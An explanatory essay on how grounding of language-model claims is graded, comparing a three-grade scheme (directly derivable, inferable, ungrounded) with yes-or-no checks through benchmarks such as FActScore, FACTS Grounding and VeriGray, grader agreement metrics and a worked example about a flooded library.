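# Grading claims as directly derivable, inferable or ungrounded, compared with yes-or-no grounding checks

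## What does it mean for a claim to be grounded in a source?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often writes from a source, as when it summarises a report, answers a question about a contract, or turns several web pages into a paragraph at the top of the search results. A claim is grounded if the source supports it and ungrounded otherwise. Researchers often call ungrounded claims hallucinations, but they also use that word for false claims, which causes confusion. To check whether a claim is grounded, they have a person or a model grader compare it with the source and give a verdict, usually yes or no. A model grader is a second language model, used because people are slow and expensive.

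### Checking a text claim by claim

Long answers usually mix supported and unsupported information. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write short biographies and compared them with Wikipedia. The average sentence held 4.4 separate pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. If a grader fails the whole text for any unsupported piece, a biography that is two-thirds supported and one that is one-tenth supported both score zero. Min and colleagues therefore scored each piece separately, and *Stick to What You Know* (2026) follows the same procedure.

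Checking whether a text is grounded begins with splitting it into separate claims. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) gives the example "the area is dense, with 8,440 residents and excellent transit", which contains three claims that may receive different grades. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the splitting instructions in *MaxIM* (2026) require the model to replace pronouns such as "it" with the nouns they refer to. The instructions in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) also require dates, quantities and negations to be kept. If a "not" is dropped, the grader judges a claim the text never made.

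The next step is to gather evidence. If the source is one short document, the grader can read all of it. If the source is Wikipedia, a search has to pick out the passages most likely to be relevant to the claim. *Stick to What You Know* uses the top five. A poor search can make a well-supported claim look ungrounded.

The grader then judges each claim against the evidence, and the score is the share that passes:

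score = number of claims the source supports ÷ number of claims in the text

A biography with 30 claims, 21 of them supported, scores 70%. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 58.3% in 2023, and those of PerplexityAI, which could search the web, averaged 71.5%. The formula gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as a wrong detail about a hobby. The score also covers only what the model wrote. A model can raise its score by writing less, as Min and colleagues acknowledge.

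### Grounding and truth

A grounding check compares a claim only with the source, so a claim can be true but ungrounded. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, models write about a place from a brief of recorded facts. One sample answer correctly names the neighbourhood at the coordinates, but the name does not appear in the brief.

The reverse happens too. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia passage crediting the film *Kick* with bringing its maker "various debutant director awards", when a table elsewhere in Wikipedia showed that he had won one. PerplexityAI repeated the plural. Against that passage alone the claim is grounded, and it is false. (The annotators, who had seen the table as well, marked it unsupported.)

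Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, chose not to judge truth and left the quality of the source to a separate check. That seems right for summaries, since a faithful summary of a mistaken report will contain the report's mistakes. This approach works less well when the reader wants a correct answer and the source is only a few words long. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied tests that compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. If the model answers correctly and adds a true detail missing from the reference, a strict grounding rule marks the answer as a hallucination.

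In practice, grounding is rarely judged entirely separately from factual correctness. The grading instructions in *WinSyn* (2026) define faithfulness as grounding in the retrieved evidence, "not factual correctness", but they also count common knowledge as supported. The grader can therefore accept some claims that rely on outside knowledge, meaning facts about the world that are not in the source.

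### Entailment and the neutral label

The idea of "support" comes largely from research on entailment. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true, and contradicts it if the claim must then be false. If the text does neither, the label is neutral. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) gives an example of how a small change in wording can change the label: "She didn't promise to help him" contradicts "She promised to help him", but is neutral towards "She promised not to help him".

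In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave these labels to about 570,000 pairs of sentences. They showed workers the caption of a photograph and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", their sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Other workers then relabelled a tenth of the pairs. Their agreement was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

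The instructions let workers use their knowledge of the world, as is typical in the field. Researchers who work with ordinary language usually accept an entailment when a typical reader would conclude that the claim is most likely true, a much looser standard than "must be true". One grader may therefore call a safe inference entailed while a stricter one calls it neutral.

Most detectors of ungrounded claims then merge neutral claims with contradicted ones. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) defines three relations between a document and a claim, but labels both contradicted claims and those absent from the document "hallucinated". *EvoTrustRAG* counts an answer as a failure if the source contradicts any claim in it or has too little information to settle one. Merging the two categories is defensible because someone who wants to rely on the source can't rely on either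 kind of claim.

Still, the merged class contains very different kinds of claims. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) took a correct sentence about a travel booking that cost 1,078.84 Canadian dollars and had a model alter it in two ways. One version changed the price to 899.50, and the other kept the price but added that it was roughly the cost of a new iPhone 14. Both were meant to get the lowest mark, though only the first would mislead a traveller about the price.

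Claims that the sources don't mention also seem to be more common than claims that the sources contradict. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. The cited pages did not mention 6.98% of the claims, contradicted 2.66%, and disagreed with each other about another 1.39%. The total of 11% is probably too high, because the study did not extract the text of cited pages written by users. If those pages supported every doubtful claim that might rest on them, the total would fall to about 5.3%.

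The neutral label covers everything from near-certain inferences to inventions. Finer schemes, such as the one in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) and the three grades of directly derivable, inferable and ungrounded, are meant to separate the two.

### A binary definition and a binary benchmark

*FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the yes-or-no check. A claim *c* is grounded in a document *doc* if a generic reader would affirm the statement "According to doc, c is ...". It is ungrounded if it conflicts with the document or if the reader cannot verify it there. The paper's grader gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold set by whoever runs the check turns the score into a verdict.

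The wording comes from Rashkin and colleagues, whose main example is a claim that the source supports but never states. The source gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The claim is that he was 25 when the album came out. The source doesn't give his age, but it is natural to say that according to the source he was 25, and Rashkin and colleagues accept the claim. They treat another case as harder. A source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy. A binary check can accept such claims without recording that they were inferred.

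FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, grades each answer as a whole as either grounded or not. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 1,719 requests, half of them private. Each request comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and an instruction to use only that document. Model graders fail an answer if any claim that needs support lacks it. A second check fails answers that stay grounded by dodging the request, such as a summary of wind power's drawbacks that mentions only "some challenges".

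In the current version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 are the graders, and a model's score is the average of the two. The best model at publication, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%. Others still use the benchmark with their own choice of graders. *Thomson* (2026) lists three, each of which gives a yes-or-no verdict.

Some of the original graders labelled individual sentences before reaching a verdict. Their instructions give an example source in which apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" is contradictory and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and either one fails the answer. The graders may use world knowledge only where it is "truly trivial". The people who wrote the requests were told to avoid anything that required mathematical or logical reasoning, so claims like the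 one about Harrison's age are probably rarer in FACTS Grounding than in ordinary use.

### Measuring the graders

Researchers test a grader by comparing its labels with the labels people gave the same answers. For each label, precision is the share of the grader's uses that are correct, and recall is the share of the items deserving the label that the grader finds. GPT-5 was a strict grader when Cheng and colleagues tested it with their new instructions. People agreed with 89% of its passes (precision), but it passed only 73% of the answers that people had passed (recall).

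Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can mislead badly when one label dominates. Jacovi and colleagues tested GPT-4o with several sets of instructions on about 400 answers, most of them grounded. With one set, it labelled nearly every answer grounded, including 98.4% of the ungrounded ones, yet still matched the human label 83.7% of the time. Balanced accuracy reveals this problem because it averages the share of grounded items labelled correctly and the share of ungrounded items labelled correctly. Here those shares are 98.6% and 1.6%, which average to about 50%, no better than random guessing. For comparison, the best grader that Bergeron and colleagues list on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven human-labelled datasets, has a balanced accuracy of 77.6%.

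Kappa measures agreement between two graders, corrected for chance. If *p* is the share of items on which they agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). Two graders who each say "grounded" 90% of the time, at random, will agree on 82% of items and have a kappa of 0.

Valjakka and colleagues used kappa to show what happens when a grader checks grounding but the goal is to measure factual correctness. Two people who labelled the same 300 answers for factual correctness reached a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then compared GPT-5.4's labels with one person's on 300 answers by a small Llama model. When told to check whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 reached 0.31 and wrongly flagged 110 answers. When told to flag only contradictions and false details, it reached 0.78 and wrongly flagged 20, but it missed 13 bad answers instead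 of one. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa rose only from 0.71 to 0.76, so the two models must have interpreted the first instruction quite differently.

### Six claims about a library

An invented example makes it easier to compare ways of grading. The source has four sentences:

> The Harlow Street library opened in March 1998. In June 2024 a pipe burst and flooded the basement, where the library kept its children's books. The water stood a metre deep for two days. The library reopened on 2 September 2024, after repairs that cost £60,000.

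A language model, asked to write about the library from this source, makes six claims:

1. The Harlow Street library opened in March 1998.
2. The bill for the repairs came to £60,000.
3. The library was 26 years old when the pipe burst.
4. The flood ruined some of the children's books.
5. The pipe burst because it was old.
6. The library's director resigned after the flood.

Claim 1 quotes the source, and claim 2 rewords it. Claim 3 requires subtraction. A reader needs to know what standing water does to paper to infer claim 4, and has to guess at a cause to reach claim 5. The model fabricated claim 6. A binary check sorts all six claims into only two categories.

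## Where do the lines between the three grades run?

The three grades sort claims by how a reader gets from the source to the claim. A claim is directly derivable if the source states it, in the same words or in a paraphrase, so a reader only has to understand the language. The claim may combine statements from different parts of the source, as long as it adds nothing to them. A claim is inferable if the source doesn't state it but a reader can reach it by reasoning from the source. A claim is ungrounded if the source neither states it nor gives adequate reason to infer it, including claims the source contradicts.

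Most of the difficulty lies in how strictly to read the words "reasoning" and "adequate". The middle grade can range from little more than sums and deductions, on a strict reading, to most of what a well-read person would guess.

### What "inferable" covers

Some claims follow from the source alone. The Harlow Street library opened in March 1998 and the pipe burst in June 2024, so the library was 26 years old at the time, and no further fact could change that. Logicians write this as D ⊨ s, meaning that the claim *s* is true whenever the document *D* is true. A claim of this kind never contains more information than the source. Here it contains less, because the two dates can't be recovered from the age.

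Other claims follow only when the reader adds a fact from elsewhere. The source gives the library's reopening date as 2 September 2024, so a reader needs a calendar to be certain that "The library reopened on a Monday" is true. The source (*D*) doesn't entail this claim (*s*) alone, but it does when combined with outside knowledge (*E*), which logicians write as D ∪ E ⊨ s.

A third group of claims stays uncertain even with outside knowledge. One example is "The flood ruined some of the children's books". The library kept the books in the basement, the water stood a metre deep there for two days, and water destroys paper. But the staff could have carried the books upstairs in the first hour, or the lowest shelf could have been above the waterline. The source makes the claim very likely but not certain, so P(s | D, E) is high but less than 1.

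How likely a claim has to be to pass is a matter of choice, but the threshold should be above one half. A grader that accepts any plausible explanation would pass both "The pipe burst because it was old" and "The pipe burst because it was new and badly fitted". These claims are incompatible, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and at most one of them can pass a threshold above one half.

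Teachers have long used a similar division for questions about a text. In 1978 the reading researchers David Pearson and Dale Johnson sorted such questions by where the answer comes from. A question is text-explicit if the text states the answer ("When did the library open?") and text-implicit if the reader has to work it out from the text ("How old was the library when the pipe burst?"). It is script-implicit if the reader has to draw on a script, or stored knowledge of how familiar events usually go ("What happened to the children's books?").

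These types correspond roughly to claims that the source states, claims that follow from it alone and claims that need outside knowledge. But Pearson and Johnson's division doesn't reflect how certain the answer is. "Because it was old" is a reasonable script-implicit answer to "Why did the pipe burst?" A teacher might accept it as a sign that the pupil has thought about the text, but someone checking whether the source supports the claim should not accept it.

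Some inferences depend on how people talk rather than on how the world works. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term conversational implicature for what a speaker implies without saying it. In a common illustration, given in *Non-monotonic reasoning in interpretation*, someone asks whether Mr X is a good linguist, hears "Well, he speaks excellent English", and concludes that he isn't. The speaker could cancel this conclusion without contradiction by adding that Mr X is a fine linguist too, whereas an entailment can't be cancelled that way.

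The library source also contains an implicature. Its statement that the basement held the children's books suggests that the novels were somewhere else. A grader who accepts "The library did not keep its novels in the basement" assumes the writer would have mentioned any novels kept there, so the claim is inferable at best.

### VeriGray's formal definitions

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* formally defines several of these distinctions. Its benchmark, VeriGray, consists of machine-written summaries that two graduate students labelled sentence by sentence. In the definitions below, ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬s is the denial of *s*. The last column shows the grade that best fits each label.

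| VeriGray label | Condition | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and every event, relation or state in *s* has an equivalent in *D* | Directly derivable |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but *s* is not Explicitly-Supported | Inferable |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | Inferable |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s | Ungrounded |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | Ungrounded |

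Nobody can read a document without knowing what its words mean, so VeriGray treats vocabulary, grammar and the conventions of language use as part of the document *D*, not *E*. The status of implicatures is unclear, because the labels require entailment, which seems to exclude them even though the conventions that produce them belong to *D*.

The extra condition for Explicitly-Supported separates claims that restate the source from claims that must be inferred from it. One news report says that officials in Moscow opened the flight recorder of a Su-24 jet on a Friday and, elsewhere, that fighters had shot the jet down on 24 November. A summary combines both facts in one sentence, which is Explicitly-Supported because every event in it has a counterpart in the report. Another report says that Eugene, in the United States, won the right to host the 2021 athletics world championships, and that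 Osaka had also received the 2007 event without a bidding process. The summary adds that this was "not the first time", which is Implicitly-Supported because it follows from the report but isn't stated there.

The main example of an Out-Dependent sentence comes from a golf report, which says that Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and received his sixth in 1986. The summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. This is correct because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but a reader has to know about that custom to see that.

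A golf fan knows that a sixth green jacket means a sixth Masters title and would read the summary as a paraphrase, but someone who has never watched golf may take it for an invention. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* uses this case to criticise the rule of Rashkin and colleagues, who judge a claim by whether a generic reader would accept it. Real annotators differ in cultural background and expertise, and instructions often don't tell them how much of their own knowledge they may use.

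The same golf report also led to a fabrication. Players hit five holes-in-one that day, equalling a record, but one summary credits the record to Camilo Villegas, who hit two of them. An example of Contradicting comes from a preview of a title fight, which says that José Aldo is making his eighth defence of the belt. The summary attributes the eighth defence to his challenger, Conor McGregor.

Annotators reach a label through a decision tree:

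1. Does the sentence contain a fact? If it doesn't, like "would you like to learn more?", it gets the label No-Fact.
2. Does the document support the sentence? If it does, the annotator decides whether the document states it (Explicitly-Supported) or only implies it (Implicitly-Supported).
3. If the document doesn't support it, would outside knowledge complete the support? The annotator searches the web, and has to record the address of a reliable page before choosing Out-Dependent.
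4. If that fails too, does the document rule the sentence out? If it does, the label is Contradicting, and otherwise it is Fabricated.

A sentence is Ambiguous if it has two readings that would get different labels. One summary says that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. The three grades have no counterpart to Ambiguous or No-Fact, so a team using them has to deal with both problems earlier, when it splits the text into claims.

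VeriGray's groups differ from the three grades. It counts Explicitly-Supported and Implicitly-Supported sentences as faithful, Fabricated and Contradicting ones as unfaithful, and Out-Dependent and Ambiguous ones as "not sure". One of its dividing lines therefore splits the inferable grade. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to isolate the cases on which annotators' policies differ, but the line between stating and inferring matters more to a reader who wants to distinguish what the source states from what someone has inferred from it.

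VeriGray's definitions are clearer than those of FaithBench, the earlier benchmark from which it took its documents, because two of FaithBench's labels depend on the annotator's taste. Benign covers hallucinations that are supported by common sense, world knowledge or logic and that a reader finds acceptable or welcome. Questionable covers cases where the "classification may differ depending on whom you ask". In one FaithBench document, a report on the Booker Prize, the prize is in its 46th year, and the summary calls it the 2014 prize. All the annotators marked the summary sentence as consistent, but under VeriGray's rules it is Out-Dependent, because checking it requires knowing when the prize began.

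Even so, the formal definitions don't quite capture what "inferable" should mean, because they have no place for claims that are very likely but not certain. Nothing strictly entails that the flood ruined any books, so that claim is labeled Fabricated, the same as the claim that the director resigned. Annotators probably read "entails" more loosely, but then the formula doesn't describe how they label claims.

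The definition of Out-Dependent is also too broad. Suppose the text about the library includes the sentence "Burst pipes often flood basements". The source doesn't contain this claim, but outside knowledge entails it. The source and outside knowledge together therefore entail it too, which makes it Out-Dependent even though the source contributes nothing. A claim should count as inferable only if it needs the source, so the definition should add the condition E ⊭ s, meaning that outside knowledge alone doesn't entail the claim. For claims that are likely rather than entailed, the equivalent condition is P(s | D, E) > P(s | E), meaning that the source makes the claim more likely than outside knowledge alone does.

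The label also depends on whether the claim is true. According to one summary, a factory's most recent explosion was in July 2013. The source document mentions that explosion but not whether there were later ones, and VeriGray labels the sentence Out-Dependent. If the factory had exploded again in 2014, the sentence would be Fabricated, even with the same source document. A grader can't tell which label applies without checking facts outside the source, so this part of the scheme isn't purely a grounding check.

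VeriGray also assumes that the document and outside knowledge never contradict each other. Without that assumption, a single false statement in the document would make any invented claim follow from *D* and *E* together, because contradictory premises entail everything. Real sources do contain mistakes, as the Wikipedia passage about the awards for *Kick* did, so graders need a rule for them. The simplest rule is that outside knowledge may add to what the source says but not correct it.

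### Grading the six claims

The grades of the library claims depend on how much inference the grader allows. The table adds the claim about Monday to the original six.

| Claim | The source alone must entail it | Outside knowledge may help, but the claim must be certain | Outside knowledge may help, and the claim need only be very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opened in March 1998 | Directly derivable | Directly derivable | Directly derivable |
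| 2. Repair bill of £60,000 | Directly derivable | Directly derivable | Directly derivable |
| 3. 26 years old when the pipe burst | Inferable | Inferable | Inferable |
| Reopened on a Monday | Ungrounded | Inferable | Inferable |
| 4. Flood ruined some children's books | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | Inferable |
| 5. Pipe burst because it was old | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | Ungrounded |
| 6. Director resigned after the flood | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | Ungrounded |

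The last column best fits the definition of inferable, because a reader who knows what standing water does to paper has adequate reason to believe claim 4. That makes two of the original six claims directly derivable, two inferable and two ungrounded.

Claim 5 is the ungrounded claim that comes closest to being inferable. The pipe burst in June, which makes frost an unlikely cause, and a library that opened 26 years earlier may well have had old pipes. But the source doesn't say how old this pipe was, and pipes also burst because of high pressure, bad joints and careless builders. Claim 6 is also ungrounded, but it is an invention rather than a guess from the evidence, because nothing in the source bears on it.

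A stricter rule than any in the table would accept only what the source states, and claim 3 would then fail too. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) reports that this rule was applied inconsistently in a dataset from SciHal 2025, a competition to detect ungrounded claims in AI-written answers to scientific questions. Some claims were labelled "entailment" only if the reference stated them outright, while others got that label when the reference merely implied them. With labelling like this, two, three or four of the six library claims could pass, depending on who labelled them.

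### The dispute of 2005 and 2006

Researchers have argued about these rules since they began testing computers on inference. In 2005 Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised a competition in which programs had to decide whether one short text entailed another. Strict entailment was too demanding for ordinary writing, so the organisers proposed a looser standard, under which one text entails another if a typical reader of the first, using common background knowledge, would find the second most likely true (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2023, *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*). By that standard, claims 1 to 4 about the library are all entailed.

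The organisers meant their definition to start a discussion. Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch replied the same year with a paper in whose title they asked whether local textual inference can "be defined or circumscribed". They wanted the task to specify whether an inference may use world knowledge and, if so, what type. They also wanted annotators to label the type of each inference, to avoid confusing entailments with implicatures.

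Christopher Manning, a computer scientist and linguist at Stanford, answered in a manuscript listed in his *Papers and publications* as *Local Textual Inference*. In the subtitle he conceded that such inference is hard to circumscribe, but added that "you know it when you see it". According to Kalouli and colleagues, he argued that untrained people should label texts as they would read them in real life, without guidelines or definitions.

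The abstract of Manning's talk *Robust Textual Inference*, from the same year (Manning, 2006), shows what he had in mind. The aim is to draw conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense is necessary. His example is a report that Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss abolishing farming subsidies in Europe and the US. A program should conclude that Bush has met Prodi and that the US has farming subsidies, but it would be "a big mistake" to conclude that Bush abolished subsidies in Europe.

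Those conclusions illustrate all three grades. The report states that the two men met, presupposes that the subsidies exist, and gives no reason to think that Bush abolished any. Manning's task needed only two outcomes because he wanted to build better search engines. Someone searching for evidence of American farming subsidies would find the report useful whether it stated or presupposed that they exist, but someone quoting it needs to know which conclusions it states.

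The field mostly followed Manning, though neither side won the argument outright. The large datasets of the following years, including Bowman and colleagues', relied on ordinary people and short instructions. Kalouli and colleagues tried the other approach on SICK, a collection of 9,927 sentence pairs derived from picture captions. They wrote detailed guidelines and labeled much of the collection automatically, using programs that apply explicit logical rules. They concluded that clear guidelines are possible but that no amount of detail completely removes disagreement.

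Kalouli and colleagues give the example "The woman is cutting a tomato". A logician would say it doesn't follow that she is slicing it, since she might be cutting it into squares. Most people would probably say it does follow, though some would hesitate. Kalouli and colleagues therefore propose giving one label to strictly logical inferences and another to nonsensical ones, while recording the spread of opinion for the common-sense cases in between. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, likewise found that disagreements often persist no matter how many people give a rating.

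Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch seem to me right about claims that follow from the source alone, where a rule can usually settle the grade.

Manning's argument is stronger for claims that are merely likely. Even if a rule sets the threshold, people still have to judge whether a claim reaches it.

### Kinds of support and the tacit premise

Twenty years later, the idea of labelling types of inference has come back, this time to help people who read AI-written answers. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a list of ways a source can support a claim. Their candidates include direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction (reasoning from evidence to a likely conclusion) and deduction that depends on an extra assumption.

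Four commercial AI systems answered a question about the quarterly revenue of Acme, an invented company whose report gave "total revenue" of $847.2 million. One system copied the figure, and another quoted it with the words around it. A third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which assumes that the person asking meant total revenue. A yes-or-no check passes all four answers. The question "Is Acme doing well?" is harder, because answering it from the report requires first deciding what "doing well" means.

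Sarkar and colleagues worry that a reader who sees the label "supported" will not ask how the source supports the claim. Their scheme is still being planned. They intend to collect candidate relations from linguistics and philosophy, then keep those that annotators can reliably tell apart and that make a difference to readers.

They also raise an objection to their own idea: "almost any inference can be described as requiring a tacit premise". A tacit premise is an unstated assumption that the reasoning needs. If the source says "The cat sat on the mat", a reader can infer that an animal sat on the mat, but only by assuming that a cat is an animal. If every inference needs a premise from outside the source, nothing follows from the source alone, yet letting graders add any premise they like would make every claim follow from it.

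VeriGray's definitions answer the first half of the objection fairly well. Being an animal is part of what the word "cat" means, so that fact belongs to the document and not to outside knowledge. Arithmetic needs no outside premise either, since it holds whatever the facts are. Claim 3 does assume that a library's age is counted from the day it opened and not from the day builders finished the walls, but most readers would take that as the ordinary meaning of the words.

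The line between linguistic and factual premises is not sharp, though. A golf writer could reasonably say that "green jacket" is just another term for the Masters title, in which case the Nicklaus summary needs no outside knowledge. Under VeriGray, that would move the sentence from "not sure" to "faithful". In the three-grade scheme, the claim usually stays inferable whichever kind of premise it needs, because that grade covers both. The exception is a premise that turns an inference into a paraphrase, as the golf writer's would.

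The second half of the objection is more serious. Claim 5 follows from the source if the grader adds the premise that pipes in 26-year-old buildings burst only because of age. VeriGray excludes this premise because it is false and an annotator would have to find a reliable page that states it. But a true premise can also cause trouble. Suppose a local newspaper reported that the library's director resigned in August 2024. The newspaper gives the date of the resignation and the source gives the date of the flood, so together they entail claim 6. If the newspaper didn't mention the flood, the claim also meets the extra condition that outside knowledge alone must not entail it. Yet nobody could have worked out from the source that the director resigned.

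The grading instructions therefore have to limit outside knowledge to general facts that readers can be expected to know, such as what water does to paper, and exclude news about the particular people and events in the source. People still have to judge what counts as general knowledge. Most golfers know the Masters custom but few other people do, so a team grading sports reports might allow it, while a team grading medical notes would have no reason to. The objection shows that someone has to set this limit, but it doesn't follow that the grades are meaningless once the limit is set.

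Having graders write the premise down helps. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the link between evidence and conclusion a warrant, and Sarkar and colleagues suggest his model of argument as a starting point. The warrant for claim 4 is that books left in water for two days are usually ruined, which few people would dispute. The warrant for claim 5 has to be something like "when a pipe in an older building bursts, age is usually the reason", and a grader who has written that down can see that it needs evidence.

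### Other schemes with three labels

Many fact-checking systems also use three labels, but they usually divide claims differently. A common set, which Schopf and colleagues mention, is "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Under these labels, claims 1 to 4 about the library are all supported if the grader permits likely inferences. Claim 6 gets "not enough information", and "The library reopened in October 2024" is refuted. These labels separate false claims from unmentioned ones, which are both ungrounded under the three grades, but they don't separate what the source states from what follows from it. SciHal 2025 divides claims the same way, into "entailment", "unverifiable" and "contradiction".

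Label names can mislead. Sarkar and colleagues describe AttrScore, which labels statements attributable, extrapolatory or contradictory. "Extrapolatory" means that the source doesn't support the statement, though it sounds like a word for inferences. Anyone who matched AttrScore labels to the three grades by name would wrongly grade the claim about the director's resignation as inferable.

These schemes divide the unsupported claims and the three grades divide the supported ones, so a team can combine them into four labels: stated, inferable, absent and contradicted. VeriGray does roughly this, and also divides inferable claims by whether the reader needs outside knowledge.

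Partial support, on a scale of full, partial and no support, differs from the middle grade here, "inferable". A claim is partially supported when the source covers only part of it, and inferable when the reader has to reason from the source to reach it. For example, a source that gives a library's reopening date but doesn't mention a new director partially supports the sentence "The library reopened on 2 September 2024 under a new director". Splitting the sentence into two claims removes the partial support, because the date is directly derivable and the new director is ungrounded.

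Claim 3, "The library was 26 years old when the pipe burst", can't be split because it makes a single assertion. The source doesn't state the claim but supports it completely, so it should be graded as full support on a scale of full, partial and no support. A grader who calls it partial because the age isn't in the text is marking down correct arithmetic. The opposite mistake is to call the sentence about the new director inferable because the source supports half of it, which suggests that a careful reader could have worked out the other half.

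People also sometimes say that a source "partly supports" a claim when they mean that the evidence is weak. Splitting the claim doesn't help here, and the grader has to decide whether the evidence makes the claim very likely. The library's age, for example, is evidence for claim 5, but it is too weak to make the claim very likely.

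## How could a third grade make the measurement more accurate?

Graders who use three grades have to draw two lines where a yes-or-no check draws one. The usual reason for taking that trouble is accuracy, which can mean at least four things here:

1. The grader's labels match the labels that people give the same claims.
2. The yes-or-no verdict is right more often, once someone has collapsed the finer grades into two.
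3. The grader puts claims in the right order, from best supported to worst supported.
4. People who rely on the grades make better decisions, such as which claims to check by hand.

One grader can be more accurate than another on the three grades but less accurate on yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose people have graded 100 claims as directly derivable, inferable or ungrounded, and two models grade the same claims. Grader A makes twelve mistakes, all between directly derivable and inferable. Grader B makes only six, all between inferable and ungrounded, so it gets 94 grades right to A's 88. But if inferable claims count as grounded, all of A's yes-or-no verdicts are correct and six of B's are wrong.

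Matching human judgments can be the wrong target. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found signs that people pass a whole summary when most of its sentences are supported, so a grader can agree with them more often by being equally lenient. Agreement is also a poor guide to which model will make the same decisions as people. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, had five models rate online comments for toxicity. Under one assumption about how often human raters hesitate, the model that best matched the majority label made the same allow-or-block decision as people on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for the model that did best on those decisions.

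### The convention inside a yes-or-no check

A yes-or-no check has to count inferable claims as either grounded or ungrounded, and published instructions differ on which. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of conversations about reference documents and planted a single flaw in one conversation of each pair. To make sure there were no other flaws, they had a model grader check the remaining claims against the documents. They told the grader that "reasonable inferences or synthesis across multiple context statements also count as grounded", but that unsupported extrapolation and invented details fail.

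Zhang and colleagues instructed their grader to accept a sentence from a summary only if the source directly supports or trivially entails everything in it, and to "label the sentence as not faithful" when in doubt.

Each rule suits its purpose. Tang and colleagues wanted to discard conversations with invented content, and a stricter rule would also have discarded good ones. Zhang and colleagues were looking for small errors that human labellers had missed. But the two rules give different scores to the same text. Of the six claims about the Harlow Street library, the *RankJudge* rule would probably pass four. The *Averaging Bias* rule would pass two or three, depending on whether the grader thinks the subtraction needed to work out the library's age is trivial.

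Other instructions fall in between. One of the wordings in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) requires information to be "directly present in the evidence or derivable through logical inference". This wording allows the claim about the library's age, but arguably not the claim that books were ruined, which is only very likely.

Graders may also apply a standard that nobody chose. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a model grader marked down interpretations that people had accepted, often on the grounds that they added something "not explicitly stated". It also gave top marks to some answers that repeated the topic of the original remark but barely interpreted it.

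How a yes-or-no check treats inferable claims can greatly change its result. Suppose a text makes 100 claims. The source states 60 of them, another 25 can be inferred from it, and 15 are ungrounded. A strict check that passes only stated claims would give an ungrounded rate of 40%, while a lenient check that also passes inferable claims would give 15%.

The two checks agree on 75 of the 100 claims, the 60 that both pass and the 15 that both fail. By chance they would agree on 57% (0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15), so kappa is (0.75 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.42. Neither grader has made a mistake, and they agree on every fact about the source, but someone who saw only the kappa would think at least one of them was unreliable. If both had used the three grades with the same definitions, they would have agreed on all 100 claims, and a reader could have worked out either check's pass rate from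 the result.

A yes-or-no check loses information needed to rank claims by how directly the source supports them. The same 100 claims form 2,775 pairs with different grades. A flawless lenient check can't separate stated claims from inferable ones, which make up 1,500 of those pairs. If it guesses on them, it ranks 73% of all pairs correctly. A flawless strict check has to guess only on the 375 pairs of an inferable and an ungrounded claim, so it ranks 93% correctly.

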